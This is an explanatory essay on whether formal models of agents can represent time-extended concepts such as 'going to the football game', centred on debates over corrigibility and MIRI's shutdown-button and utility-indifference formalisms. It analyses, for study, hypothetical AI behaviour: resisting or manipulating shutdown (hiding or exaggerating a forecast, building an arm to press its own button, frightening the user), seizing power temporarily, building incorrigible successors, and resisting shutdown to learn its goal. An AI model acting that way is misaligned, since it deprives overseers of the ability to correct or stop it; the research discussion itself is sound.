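# Can formal models of agents represent time-extended concepts such as a planned activity?

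## The question, and the example of going to a football game

A time-extended concept applies to a stretch of time, including what somebody does, expects and intends during it, and not only to how things stand afterwards. Moving house and keeping a promise are examples. People often want things of this kind, and some researchers would like future AI systems to want them too. The question is whether mathematical models of agents (an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of something) can represent such concepts.

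The football game example comes from *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a December 2021 post by the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes. He asked readers to think about the concept of "going to the football game", which he described as a big bundle of associations: things one does now, things one will do later, background meaning, and expectations about what will happen during the outing and what will come of it. People can easily match plans to bundles like this, and Byrnes expected that future AI systems would be able to as well.

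He needed the example for an argument about corrigibility. In the narrow sense he used, a corrigible AI lets people shut it down or change it, and neither resists this nor brings it about. His sketch of such an AI scores plans partly by how well they fit the concept "the humans will remain in control". This differs from "the humans will ultimately wind up in control", which an AI could achieve by taking all power away from people now and handing it back much later. Telling the two concepts apart requires considering what happens in between.

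### The basic terms

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, for example that the fan is on the platform at twenty past one with the ticket in her pocket. The *end state* is the state after a plan is finished, and Byrnes mostly means a time long after. The modeller chooses how finely to divide time. A commenter on his post gave the example of a pupil who, when thinking about the school timetable, can treat a whole history lesson as one state, while inside the lesson the states may be the Iron Age and the twenty-first century.

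A *history* is the whole sequence of states and actions, sometimes called a trajectory or universe-history. A *plan* is a course of action that an agent considers or has adopted. Plans are usually incomplete. For example, the fan has decided to go to the game but hasn't yet chosen a train. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet, including ones that never come up, such as a forged ticket or a flooded train line.

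A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Authors differ on whether an outcome is an end state or a history, and the difference matters a good deal. A *world model* is the agent's internal representation of how the world works, which it uses to predict the results of plans. For Byrnes, concepts like the football game are part of the world model. A *match score* is a number for how well a plan or a stretch of events fits such a concept.

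### The exchange between Byrnes and Skade

The example came up again years later in the comments under the post, probably in early 2025, since Byrnes says there that he wrote a March 2023 post two years earlier. Simon Skade, who posts as Towards_Keeperhood and did alignment research from February 2022 to August 2025, found the plan-scoring proposal far too abstract. He argued that if Byrnes thought it was coherent, he should write it down in mathematics. Skade suggested that Byrnes could use a toy environment that keeps the relevant properties of the world, and define "the human remains in control" there.

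Byrnes answered by quoting his own football passage. The idea in it was true and important, he wrote, and "quite foreign compared to the formalisms that I've seen from MIRI or Stuart Armstrong". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that spent years on the mathematics of highly capable agents. It had a taste for stripped-down settings: a 2016 document on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defends one line of this work as the simplest formal environment for studying toy models of reasoners with limited powers of deduction. Armstrong is a mathematician, for many years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who proposed ways of making an AI indifferent to its own shutdown and later worked on how to infer what people prefer. (Skade and others dispute Byrnes's account of what MIRI assumed.)

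Byrnes said he could not offer a mathematical theory that comfortably accommodates "going to the football game", and would not publish one if he could, because he would consider it an infohazard, meaning knowledge that does harm by spreading. But he said it was obviously possible, because human brains do it. A few lines later he claimed that nobody knows how to formalise pattern-matching to fuzzy, learned, time-extended concepts. This claim is much broader than his remark about MIRI and Armstrong, which covers only the parts of their work he had seen. "Nobody" includes logicians, linguists and psychologists who never had AI safety in mind, and a single good counterexample would refute the claim.

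Skade replied that if a human concept is incoherent, an AI guided by it will probably fall into a money pump, a cycle of trades that each look like an improvement to the AI but together leave it worse off. If the concept is coherent, he argued, it is already just mathematics, and one can strip away the fuzzy real-world parts and study the essence in a toy environment. He wrote that good abstract concepts, such as probability, fairness, force and mass, usually have simple mathematical cores, though he did not claim that the cores are easy to find.

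Byrnes said that fuzzy concepts need not be incoherent, and he seems to be right. Suppose a person gives every plan one number for how well it fits "going to the game", say 1 for ninety minutes in the stands and 0.5 for forty-five. Because numbers are ordered, her ranking cannot be circular, however fuzzy the concept is. A money pump could exploit someone who, comparing plans two at a time, rates A above B, B above C, and C above A. People do sometimes judge like that, so Skade's worry stands, though it isn't about fuzziness.

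Byrnes agreed that it was "just math" ("isn't everything?"), but he still did not know how to formalise it. He also thought Skade had misread the post as a plan that would work, when he had meant it as a rebuttal to people who thought the whole line of research was doomed. He pointed out that someone who doesn't know how to carry out a strategy for settling the Riemann hypothesis can still refute a supposed proof that the strategy will never work. He added that he had become somewhat more sceptical of the research direction since 2023.

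### Encoding, specifying and learning

Byrnes and Skade are partly addressing different questions, because to "represent" a concept in a formalism can mean three things. The formalism *encodes* the concept if some object in it draws the right distinctions. A person can *specify* the concept if she can write that object down. A procedure can *learn* the concept if it can obtain that object from data.

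Going to a football game is easy to encode in principle. In a tiny world with ten places and twenty moments, a fan's movements follow one of 10²⁰ possible sequences. Suppose a football supporter had a verdict on each sequence, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. If her verdicts depend only on the movements, some function matches all of them, whichever supporter we choose. Nobody will ever write that function out as a table, because at one entry per second it would take about three trillion years. Skade's "already just mathematics" is true in this sense, but it gives very little help to someone who wants to build something.

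The argument from brains is that children learn the concept of going to a game from outings, talk and television, so some physical process must turn experience into a working matcher. It doesn't follow that there is a formula short enough for a person to write, or that people who have the concept can say what is in it. Byrnes had given a reason for doubt in an earlier comment under the same post, saying that a utility function is tricky to write by hand because the world is complicated and an AI needs a giant vocabulary of learned patterns to want anything of significance in it.

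Byrnes and Skade's real disagreement is about specifying the concept. Byrnes holds that nobody can specify the concept as people have it. Skade wants to specify a simplified version, and trusts that it will keep what matters.

A concept can range over time and still be easy to specify. A question put to Raelifin (the alignment researcher Max Harms, who has tried to formalise corrigibility) describes an agent in a gridworld, a simulated board of squares. The agent should never walk within five squares of a flag and, less importantly, should eat all the apples. No straightforward ranking of end states captures this goal, because it depends on where the agent has been. Yet the questioner guessed that such an agent would be pretty easy to build, either by training it or just programming it. It helps that "within five squares of a flag" has an exact definition.

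### Six cases

"Going to the football game" comes with no such definition. Six invented cases, all set on the same Saturday, pull its ingredients apart.

| Case | What happens | What the person intends | End state, coarsely described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | She takes the train to the stadium, watches the whole match and goes home | To see the game | At home, with a ticket stub, knows the score |
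| Called off on the way | She is on the train when the league calls off the match, and she turns back | To see the game | At home, with an unused ticket; there is no score |
| At the stadium only to deliver food | She is inside from kick-off to the final whistle, carrying crates to a kitchen | To deliver the food and get paid | At home, no stub, knows the score from the loudspeakers |
| Stayed home | She reads on the sofa and looks up the score; a friend brings her a stub as a souvenir | To have a quiet afternoon | At home, with a ticket stub, knows the score |
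| Left at half-time | She watches the first half, gets cold and leaves | At first to see the whole game, later to get warm | At home, with a ticket stub, knows the half-time score |
| Attended through a remote headset | She sits at home in a headset that shows the live view from a seat in the stands, next to friends who do the same | To see the game with her friends | At home, no stub, knows the score |

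The last column deliberately omits detail. If it described every atom, no two of these evenings would end in the same state, because the woman who attended would remember the match and might have mud on her shoes. Byrnes conceded in another comment that a ranking of complete states can imitate any ranking of histories, because the laws of physics also run backwards and a complete description of the world at some later midnight therefore fixes everything that led up to it. He thought this was an irrelevant technicality, since it would turn an everyday preference into an unfathomably complicated one about the positions of atoms.

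### What a formalism has to handle

It is easy enough to take Skade's advice and try a toy version. Let the toy world record only where the person is at each minute, and let the match score be the share of the match that she spends inside the stadium:

M(h) = (minutes of the match she spends inside the stadium) / (minutes the match lasts),

with M(h) = 0 if there is no match. Down the table, the six histories score 1, 0, 1, 0, ½ and 0.

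The rule is right in one important respect, since it scores attending the game 1 and staying home 0 even though both afternoons finish in the same coarse end state. A function of that end state alone would give both the same score, so a formalism for concepts like this one has to take into account events along the way.

It also has to allow for *degrees*, and the rule does this only moderately well. A score of one half for leaving at half-time looks reasonable. But people surely don't judge attendance in strict proportion to time spent at the game. Somebody who leaves two minutes early to beat the traffic has still been to the game, and somebody who goes in only to use the toilet has not been to it at all.

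The woman delivering crates of food also satisfies the rule completely. Requiring her to face the pitch wouldn't fix this, because people who deliver food sometimes stop to watch a corner kick, and many paying spectators spend the match looking at their phones. She differs from a spectator in her reason for coming. A history that lists only places and times omits that reason, so the model has to include *intention*, either as part of the state or as something inferred from behaviour.

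The rule assigns 0 to the called-off match, the same value it would assign if the fan had never set out. Yet most English speakers would say that "she is going to the game" was true when she was on the train at one o'clock, even though the visit never took place. The formalism must therefore be able to represent *unfinished actions*. These are more common than they sound, because every plan is an unfinished action when someone evaluates it.

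The headset case also scores 0, which may be the right answer, though people will argue about it. The headset keeps the live match and the company but drops the journey, the crowd and the cold. Byrnes described a similar split in a comment about two colleagues at a rainforest charity, who share the goal of saving the rainforest but would differ in their answers to twenty weird hypothetical cases. So a formalism can't be expected to settle every new variant of a concept, but it should have some way to extend the concept to the variant or detect that the concept is breaking down. Byrnes suggested that an AI could detect when the associations that make up a concept no longer go together as they usually do, and then rate the plan lower or ask a person.

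Nobody learned any of this from a definition. A reader who has never thought about the headset can still sort most of the table in a minute from what she has picked up over the years, so a satisfactory account has to cover *acquisition from experience*. Byrnes guessed that an AI could acquire such concepts much as people do, from books and videos, presumably by predictive learning (guessing what comes next in the data and correcting the errors), perhaps with other things added. He called the question very important, hard and open, and said that his guess did not answer it.

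The concept also has to help the fan choose at breakfast between the game and the garden, which a rule that could only grade finished afternoons would not do. Her plan at that point has two fixed points, a ticket and a three o'clock kick-off, and is otherwise mostly gaps. How well it fits the concept affects what she does. On the train she applies the concept again. When the news arrives, she could still ride to the stadium and sit on the steps outside, but the trip no longer fits what she set out to do, so she gets off at the next station.

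## Utility over end states, over histories and over policies

A utility function can assign different numbers to two afternoons only if the modeller has described them as different outcomes. The choice of *domain*, the set of things that get numbers, therefore limits what the fan can want in the model.

Utility is usually defined over end states, histories or policies. Following a policy π in a particular world produces a history d(π), or a probability distribution over histories if chance plays a part. A history h finishes in an end state e(h). Each step loses information, because many policies can produce the same history and many histories can finish in the same end state. A utility over end states is therefore a restricted kind of utility over histories, U(h) = v(e(h)), where v assigns a number to each end state.

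### What end states leave out

No v can separate the woman who attended from the woman who stayed home, since their coarse end states are the same. The table of six cases has another, less obvious pair like this. The woman who delivered food and the woman in the headset both finish at home with no stub, knowing the score. An AI that chose for her by these end states would be indifferent between her spending the afternoon hauling crates and spending it watching football with her friends.

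Histories can separate both pairs. But the toy histories record only where she is, so they don't distinguish delivering food from attending. The coarse end states do distinguish them, because they record the ticket stub. The result therefore depends on both the choice of domain and how finely the modeller describes things within it.

The two concepts of human control work the same way. Let c(t) be 1 if humans are in control in year t and 0 if they aren't. "The humans will ultimately wind up in control" depends only on c in the final year, while "the humans will remain in control" requires c to be 1 in every year. Suppose an AI is choosing between two plans for the next century. It can leave people in charge throughout, with a 10 per cent chance that they permanently lose control to something else. Or it can seize power tomorrow, remove every threat and hand power back in year 99, with a 2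 per cent chance that the handover fails. If the AI scores the plans only on the final year, they get 0.90 and 0.98, so it seizes power. It would leave people in charge if it scored the plans on the whole century, because the first would still get 0.90 and the second would get 0.

Skade didn't see why this takes us beyond preferences about future states. In the comments on *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, he described "the human remains in control" as simply a preference that the human is in control at all future times. Byrnes had said that caring about both the year 3000 and the year 4000 still counts as caring about future states in his sense. He wanted to exclude a big role for moments *during* the course of action. Some of this dispute is about words. The smallest-c rule depends only on states, as Skade would like, but no function of the final state alone can reproduce it, which is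 what Byrnes needs.

Another commenter pointed out that earlier papers on corrigibility, including MIRI's, had already assigned utilities or rewards to histories or to every time step. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't read one of them. So if the football game doesn't fit those formalisms, it can't be because nobody working on them had thought of a utility over histories.

### Traces of the past

Byrnes concedes that, as a matter of physics, a complete description of the world at some later midnight fixes what happened the afternoon before. Defenders of end states can therefore argue that a utility function over end states can also reflect preferences about earlier events. A commenter under his post suggested assigning 0 to every state that appears in a highly ranked history and −1 to every other state. The commenter thought this would technically work, but only by having the AI play-act as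 a different kind of agent.

Such a function would be unfathomably complicated, as Byrnes said, so anyone who tries the idea in practice will settle for a few readable traces, such as a ticket stub, a memory of the second goal or mud on a shoe. But traces can mislead, as the souvenir stub does in the stayed-home case. A planner that picks plans by their traces will find that buying a stub is easier than going to the match, and a more capable planner would be better at finding such shortcuts.

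A modeller can also include a record of the past in the state. For example, the state could contain a counter n that goes up by one for each minute of the match she spends in the stadium. For a ninety-minute match, the toy score from the previous section is then n/90, which is a function of the end state. If the state records the full history instead, every utility over histories becomes a utility over end states.

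Including a diary of past events in the state is legitimate, and engineers often do it. But in the world of ten places and twenty moments, a full diary increases the number of possible end states from 10 to 10²⁰. A short diary is manageable, but someone has to know beforehand which facts about the past matter. This is easy for minutes spent in the stadium, but working out which facts matter for "going to the football game" is most of the problem of representing it.

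### The pizza argument and Shah's answer

Histories are much more expressive than end states, but one reason people still use end states is a family of arguments that link rational choice to consistent preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, presented these arguments for an AI audience in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose somebody prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to switch to pineapple. He then accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. He now has the slice he started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy, here keeping the original slice and the penny, does strictly better.

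This is a money pump like the one Skade warned of, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses the same kind of cycle to argue that circular preferences are irrational. Yudkowsky claims more broadly that many theorems support the same conclusion, that we can view an agent as having consistent utilities if it isn't hurting itself like this. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes that description of the theorems. The best-known theorem in the area, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, derives expected utility from axioms about preferences between lotteries and doesn't involve dominated strategies. Money pumps are a separate argument for accepting the axioms.

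Byrnes pointed out a different gap, which matters more for time-extended concepts. The pizza story assumes that the customer cares which pizza he ends up eating. If he cares nothing for pizza and loves making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, he spent the penny on entertainment and made no mistake. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he says that you may prefer some particular apples to others, and that his argument applies once you have fully stated your preferences.

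Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the point general in a 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any policy π, however odd, and define

u(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one π would choose at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to score 1, and no policy can score more, so π maximises expected utility. This works for the pizza customer and for every other policy, so no behaviour could show that an agent fails to maximise *some* utility over histories. The utility function has to return 0 after even one wrong action. If it gave a point for each correct action instead, and π required the agent to switch itself off at noon, the agent could disobey once and collect points all afternoon. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives the example of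 a creature that just twitches on the ground, with a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does.

Shah's function is easy to write down for anybody who has π, but it is uninformative because π is all it contains. Suppose the football fan's policy is to take the 1:05 train, watch the whole match, and turn back if the league calls it off. An afternoon when she attends the match scores 1. An afternoon when the match is called off also scores 1, because her policy requires her to turn back. Going to the same match by bus scores 0. The function measures whether she followed her policy, not whether she went to the game.

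Some function on the same domain also classifies "went to the game" correctly. But the tiny world has 2 to the power 10²⁰ possible yes-or-no concepts, and specifying one by listing its value for every history takes 10²⁰ bits, about twelve exabytes. Calling the concept "a utility over histories" does not rule out any of them.

Defenders of the pizza argument reply that real agents won't have such strange preferences, because training usually grades results and a system that paid to go in circles would score poorly. Grace accepts Shah's observation about the twitching creature but argues that there is still pressure towards coherent, goal-directed behaviour, which can act on agents and on whatever produces them. The argument is reasonable, and Byrnes himself sees very good reasons to expect powerful AIs to care about the distant future. But it is a prediction about training, which no theorem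 about rationality will prove. If it is right, it is also a mild problem for anyone who wants an AI to care about "remain in control", because grading only final results would favour "ultimately wind up in control" at least as much.

### Coherence with the outcomes fixed

A June 2024 post was titled *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* The answer depends on what we count as an outcome. Two months later, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) assigned value only to the state at the final time. In its model, time runs in steps, and the current state and action fully determine the next state.

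The pizza argument works in this setting. Let the agent hold one slice, and at each step either keep it or swap it for the next one in a circle: mushroom for pineapple, pineapple for onion, onion for mushroom. Consider the policy of always swapping. For this to be the best choice at the last step whichever slice the agent holds, three things must be true:

v(pineapple) ≥ v(mushroom), v(onion) ≥ v(pineapple), v(mushroom) ≥ v(onion).

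All three values must then be equal, so always swapping is optimal only for an agent that doesn't care which pizza it ends up with. Coherence now rules out always swapping while preferring one pizza to another.

Suppose the fan's ticket and train cost £40. Whether she goes to the game or stays in and her friend brings the souvenir, she ends up at home with a stub and the score, but going leaves her £40 poorer. Any v that increases with money therefore ranks staying in above going, and a woman who goes to every home game looks as foolish as the man paying for circular pizza swaps. Restricting utility to end states gives coherence some content, but it also excludes what the fan wants, which is to go to the game.

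One compromise is to fix the outcomes somewhere in between, as economists do. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes training penalties for language models that equal zero exactly when some objective can rationalise the model's behaviour. One penalty comes from Afriat's theorem, which gives the conditions under which a single utility function over bundles of goods could explain a list of purchases. Many lists fail that test because the outcomes are only bundles of goods. Even so, the paper presents its penalties as an addition to other training signals, since coherence doesn't restrict *which* objective explains the behaviour.

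Similarly, one could let the outcomes be histories sorted by everyday concepts, such as "went to the game", "worked in the garden" and "kept a promise". The fan could then want the game, but it would still be a mistake for her to pay to go from game to garden to cinema and back to game. This seems the sensible choice, but a coherence theorem can't supply the everyday concepts, so they would have to come from somewhere else.

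### Preferences about policies

A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that histories are not the widest domain either. One can have preferences about policies. The commenter called a utility u over policies *consequentialist* if it has the form

u(π) = v(d(π)),

where v is some function of histories. In that case any two policies that lead to the same history get the same value.

The commenter's first example of something outside this class is a deliberately silly one, a wish that the weight at position (198, 8, 2) in the 57th layer of a neural network be as high as possible. The serious example is being able to turn the AI off when we want to. Suppose one AI would obey the off-switch and another would disable it. As long as nobody reaches for the switch, both may produce the same history. Every v would then give them the same value, because v doesn't depend on what would have happened if someone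 had reached for it.

Byrnes tried to handle this with histories alone. He ranked histories in which he doesn't press the switch highest, those in which he presses it and the AI turns off second, and those in which he presses it and the AI stays on last. The commenter objected that an AI with this ranking has a reason to manipulate him into not pressing the switch. Under this ranking, shutdown has to coincide with pressing, but people want pressing to cause shutdown.

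Byrnes then suggested scoring histories from a God's-eye view that includes the AI's own algorithm, including what it is trying to do. This creates a self-reference puzzle if the AI simply plays tit for tat in the best history. An AI that searches through many strategies and picks tit for tat is running a different program, so that history is not available to it. Byrnes wrote that he had agreed with this argument, then disagreed, and then got stuck. He added that the concept he really had in mind would involve causality, counterfactuals and self-reference.

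The commenter granted that, strictly speaking, one could infer the policy from the beginning of a sufficiently detailed history, and then nothing would fall outside the class. Similarly, one could infer what happened in the afternoon from the state of every atom at midnight. With enough detail, a utility function over the narrower domain can imitate one over the wider domain, but nobody can write such a function.

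Whether someone is going to a football game also depends partly on their policy. Suppose the woman with the crates spends most of the match in the stand and moves much as a spectator does. She would have stayed away if the kitchen had cancelled its order, but the spectator would still have come. A modeller who describes only movements has to look at policies to find this difference.

### Rewards attached to single states

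Much of AI works with something narrower than a utility over histories. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, the value of a history is usually a sum of rewards for single steps:

U(h) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T).

The reward R at each step depends only on the current state s and action a. Researchers call such a reward *Markov*. The toy score for attendance has this form, as long as the state records whether the match is on, because each minute inside earns her one ninetieth. The score is therefore strictly proportional to the time she attends.

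Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such rewards can't easily express time-extended preferences, like the desire to keep a promise, unless the states are carefully designed. They credit Kasenberg and colleagues (2018) with observing that each state would have to include everything relevant from the past, and Abel and colleagues (2021) and Bowling and colleagues (2023) with stating this requirement more formally.

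The promise makes a good test, because the proof takes one line. In the morning the fan tells her sister either "I'll be at the game" (G) or "I'll be at home" (H). At one o'clock she either goes (g) or stays in (h). The afternoon state records the time and place but not what she said. There are four histories, and she wants both of those in which she keeps her word, Gg and Hh, to beat both of those in which she breaks it, Gh and Hg. Now add up the rewards:

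U(Gg) + U(Hh) = R(morning, G) + R(afternoon, g) + R(morning, H) + R(afternoon, h) = U(Gh) + U(Hg).

The kept promises and the broken ones always have the same total reward, so the kept ones can't both be better. This is true for every choice of R, so more data won't help a learner find one that works. Counting later rewards for less, as many systems do, doesn't help either, because it shrinks the afternoon terms equally on both sides.

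We can fix this by splitting the afternoon into two states, "promised to come" and "promised to stay", and giving her a reward of 1 for the matching action. More generally, if the state contains the whole past, a sum of rewards can express any utility over histories of a fixed length. The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals U(h). Reward machines, which are small automata that track which stage of a task an agent has reached, offer a systematic way to include the relevant history in the state.

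Many current systems have no hand-made list of states to split. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup point out in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that agents built on deep neural networks construct their own states, which may never satisfy the Markov assumption. Whether such an agent can keep a promise therefore depends partly on whether it has learned to remember making one.

### Thin preferences and thick concepts

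Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a utility over whole histories can capture time-extended preferences, but they worry that this freedom makes preferences hard to learn from data. If a person buys ten apples and then two oranges, one utility function explains this by a liking for apples, and another assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. The second function is Shah's construction, and the person's behaviour doesn't rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that listing comparisons between histories directly would be no better, because the list would be enormous and would give little guidance in a new situation.

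Their deeper complaint is that "preference" is a *thin* concept, which ranks one option above another but leaves out why. People choose for reasons, and those reasons involve *thick* concepts like helpfulness, honesty, beauty or health, which both describe and evaluate a thing. Without the reasons, they think, we are unlikely to predict how someone's preferences extend to new cases in ways she would endorse. In the football example, we can't work out where to rank the headset just from knowing that "attended" ranks above "stayed home".

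The best reply, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss themselves, is to treat the concepts as *features*, that is, inputs to the utility function. The fan's utility might be three times how well a plan fits "going to the game" plus twice how well it fits "staying warm", and the features would represent what those concepts mean. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that adding features up assumes people can always trade one value against another, which is sometimes false, and that calling a concept a feature risks making it look simpler than it is. For example, to judge whether an action is helpful, one has to estimate what the other person is trying to do and then decide whether the action helped.

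The answer about trade-offs is fair, but it concerns choices between concepts. A fan may be unable to compare the cup final with her sister's wedding and still know which of the two she is attending. The answer about complexity doesn't refute the reply, since a feature can be the output of any computation, including one that works out what someone is doing. But it does show that the hard part is computing the feature. Once "how well this plan fits going to the game" is an input, the utility function only has to multiply it by a weight.

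Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own proposal, *Evaluate, Commensurate, then Decide*, gives that input its own place. A separate procedure for each concept rates the options. A further step weighs the ratings against each other where it can and leaves some options unranked where it can't, and the person then acts on the result. They offer this as a model of how people choose. They suggest that the rating procedures could in principle be inferred from people's decisions, but that decisions alone may carry too little information. They think large language models are a promising alternative source, because these models may have learned roughly what many evaluative words mean by imitating human text.

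## MIRI's formal models of agents and of corrigibility

Byrnes's complaint was about formalisms from MIRI and Armstrong, each with its own notion of a plan. Most also have a place, sometimes an awkward one, to insert a match score for "going to the game" if someone already had one.

### The shutdown button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong looked for a way to design a powerful AI with no incentive to resist correction. They studied a simplified case, an AI with a shutdown button.

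MIRI's model of corrigibility has three steps: the AI takes an action a₁, makes an observation o, which includes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and takes a final action a₂. The AI maximises the expected value of U(a₁, o, a₂). These three steps make up the model's entire history, so U is a utility function over histories. A plan is a choice of a₁ together with the best a₂ for each possible observation, which makes it a policy. For example, a plan could be to take the train and turn back if the league calls off the match.

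Suppose an AI assistant is arranging the fan's Saturday. It books her a train (a₁), she may press stop (o), and it then carries on or shuts down (a₂). Soares and colleagues give the AI a normal utility function U_N, the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to write down what they want, and a second function U_S that rewards shutting down. U_N could include the match score, with, say, ten points for a full afternoon at the game. The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if she doesn't press stop and U_S if she does.

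The weather forecast is poor, and there is a 50 per cent chance that she will press stop. The assistant can leave her alone. It can also hide the forecast, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent, or exaggerate it, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. Either trick spoils the trip slightly, so that it is worth 9 points instead of 10. Let c be the number of points the assistant gets for shutting down when she tells it to. Its expected scores are:

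| c | Leave her alone | Hide the forecast | Exaggerate the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With c at 0 the assistant hides the forecast, and with c at 20 it exaggerates. Soares and colleagues prove this in general: the AI will accept a loss to prevent the press if the reward for shutdown is low enough, and to cause it if the reward is high enough. With c at 10 the assistant doesn't try to influence her, but this balance is hard to maintain, because if its prospects improve halfway through, it will want to prevent the press again, and if they get worse, it will want to be shut down.

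### Utility indifference

Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) had already described a way to keep the balance. He imagined somebody with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI planning to betray people would normally start by seizing the detonator. Armstrong wanted the AI to be indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

His method starts with a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if the result is 1. Group all possible worlds by their shared history up to X. Each group E then splits into E₁, the worlds where X = 1, and E₀, the worlds where X = 0. Let U(E) be the average utility of a set of worlds, weighted by probability. Every world ω in E₁ gets a new utility,

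v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀),

and all the other worlds keep their old one. Both halves of each group now have the same average, so the AI gains nothing by changing the chance of an explosion. Armstrong's formalism is therefore also about histories, and it even sorts them by what has happened so far.

Soares and colleagues adapted a later version of the technique, from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), to the three-step model. If nobody presses the button, the AI gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S + f(a₁), where

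f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁].

The first term adds the score the assistant would expect without a press, and the second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Suppose shutting down is worth 0 to the assistant and ignoring the button is worth −1. If it leaves her alone, f is 10 − 0 = 10, so it expects 10 points whether or not she presses stop. If it hides or exaggerates the forecast, it expects 9 points either way. It therefore leaves her alone, however likely she is to press. Once she presses, it shuts down, because f doesn't depend on a₂ and shutting down is worth more than ignoring the button.

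The method doesn't restrict what U_N measures. Armstrong designed it for utility functions too complicated for people to follow. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) say that their versions work even when the implications of the reward are not fully understood. If someone had a learned match score for "going to the game", they could use it as U_N and the proof would still hold. So the three-step model can encode the concept, but it doesn't help anyone specify or learn it.

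### Where indifference fails

In one failure, the AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. It can also build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10. The compensation raises the value of the pressed case to 10 as well, so the AI builds the arm. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", a criticism that the philosopher David Lewis made of one theory of rational choice. An assistant built this way would have an incentive to make the fan press stop whenever the league calls off a match, and it might frighten her into doing so.

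The compensation in this example depends only on a₁. If it also depended on the coin, it could equal what the AI would have got from that point had nobody pressed the button. It would then be 0 after tails, and building the arm would be worth 5, the same as watching. Soares and colleagues thought that this kind of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem. The calculation does need a real counterfactual, though, because with the arm in place the button is always pressed after tails, so there are no cases of tails without a press to average over. Armstrong had warned in 2010 that his formula could end up dividing zero by zero, which is partly why he preferred quantum measurements.

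The other failure, which is harder to fix, is that before the button is pressed, the AI acts exactly as if it never will be. Suppose the AI is writing software to run the machinery on a building site. It won't make even a small sacrifice to ensure that the machines stop when somebody presses the button, however badly the result scores under U_S, because the compensation covers the loss. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder version, in which the reward for shutting down equals whatever the AI would expect on reaching the point where the button is live. That AI may avoid reaching that point, or turn itself into an agent that has no button. The three requirements in *Utility indifference*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki of AI alignment problems, are that the AI preserve the switch, not prevent the press, and not cause it.

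Byrnes thinks a time-extended concept would help prevent an AI from building an incorrigible successor. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* he argues that an AI would build one only if it planned to, and that such a plan would fit the concept "the humans will remain in control" very badly. He admits that this doesn't cover an AI that builds one by accident. Skade asked how the AI should weigh a plan's fit with that concept against its other goal. He suggested that an AI that gives control enough weight to be safe might be useless, and that one that gives it less might disempower people through many steps that each look harmless. The proposal has no formula for the weighing, so his question remains open.

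Soares and colleagues' model also includes a time-extended concept, shutdown, which they leave undefined. They assume that the programmers have a predicate Sh that is true of exactly those final actions that "constitute a shutdown", but they say this is unrealistic. An AI halfway through constructing a building could drop the controls of its heavy machinery at once and endanger people nearby. It could instead take down everything it has built, but then part of it would have to keep running for days. Shutting down takes time, the order of the steps matters, and people could disagree about when it is complete.

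### What Yudkowsky assumes about preferences

The dispute over MIRI's assumptions is about Yudkowsky's informal arguments. Byrnes corrected his post once he learned that the papers use histories, but he still thought that these arguments rely on powerful AIs caring only about the future, usually the distant future.

His main example is what Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that is unsure what its goal should be may still resist shutdown, even though people know better. Suppose there are three candidate goals, each equally likely to be the right one. If the AI picks one and pursues it, it gets 1 when it is right and 0 otherwise, for an average of about 0.33. If it shuts down, the humans, who know which goal is right, achieve 0.8, so deferring is better than guessing. But the AI can get perhaps 0.95 by resisting shutdown, studying the humans until it knows the right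 goal, and then pursuing that goal more competently than they would. In Byrnes's version, the AI finds out what somebody wants by disassembling her brain.

The argument is certainly based on how each option turns out. If all three candidate goals included a heavy penalty for resisting shutdown, the third option would lose, which is roughly Byrnes's point. But the argument only requires that the goals lack that penalty, so they could still be goals about histories.

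Byrnes also cited a 2018 comment in which Yudkowsky called corrigibility "anti-natural", while acknowledging that Yudkowsky doesn't state the assumption there and that the comment also involves other considerations. Byrnes thought that almost everything in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* would be trivially false without the assumption.

Skade thought Yudkowsky meant something broader, utilities over whole worlds. A world here is like a computer program that contains the agent and unfolds over time, so an agent could want diamonds while the stars are burning and paperclips afterwards. It would just need a more complicated utility function.

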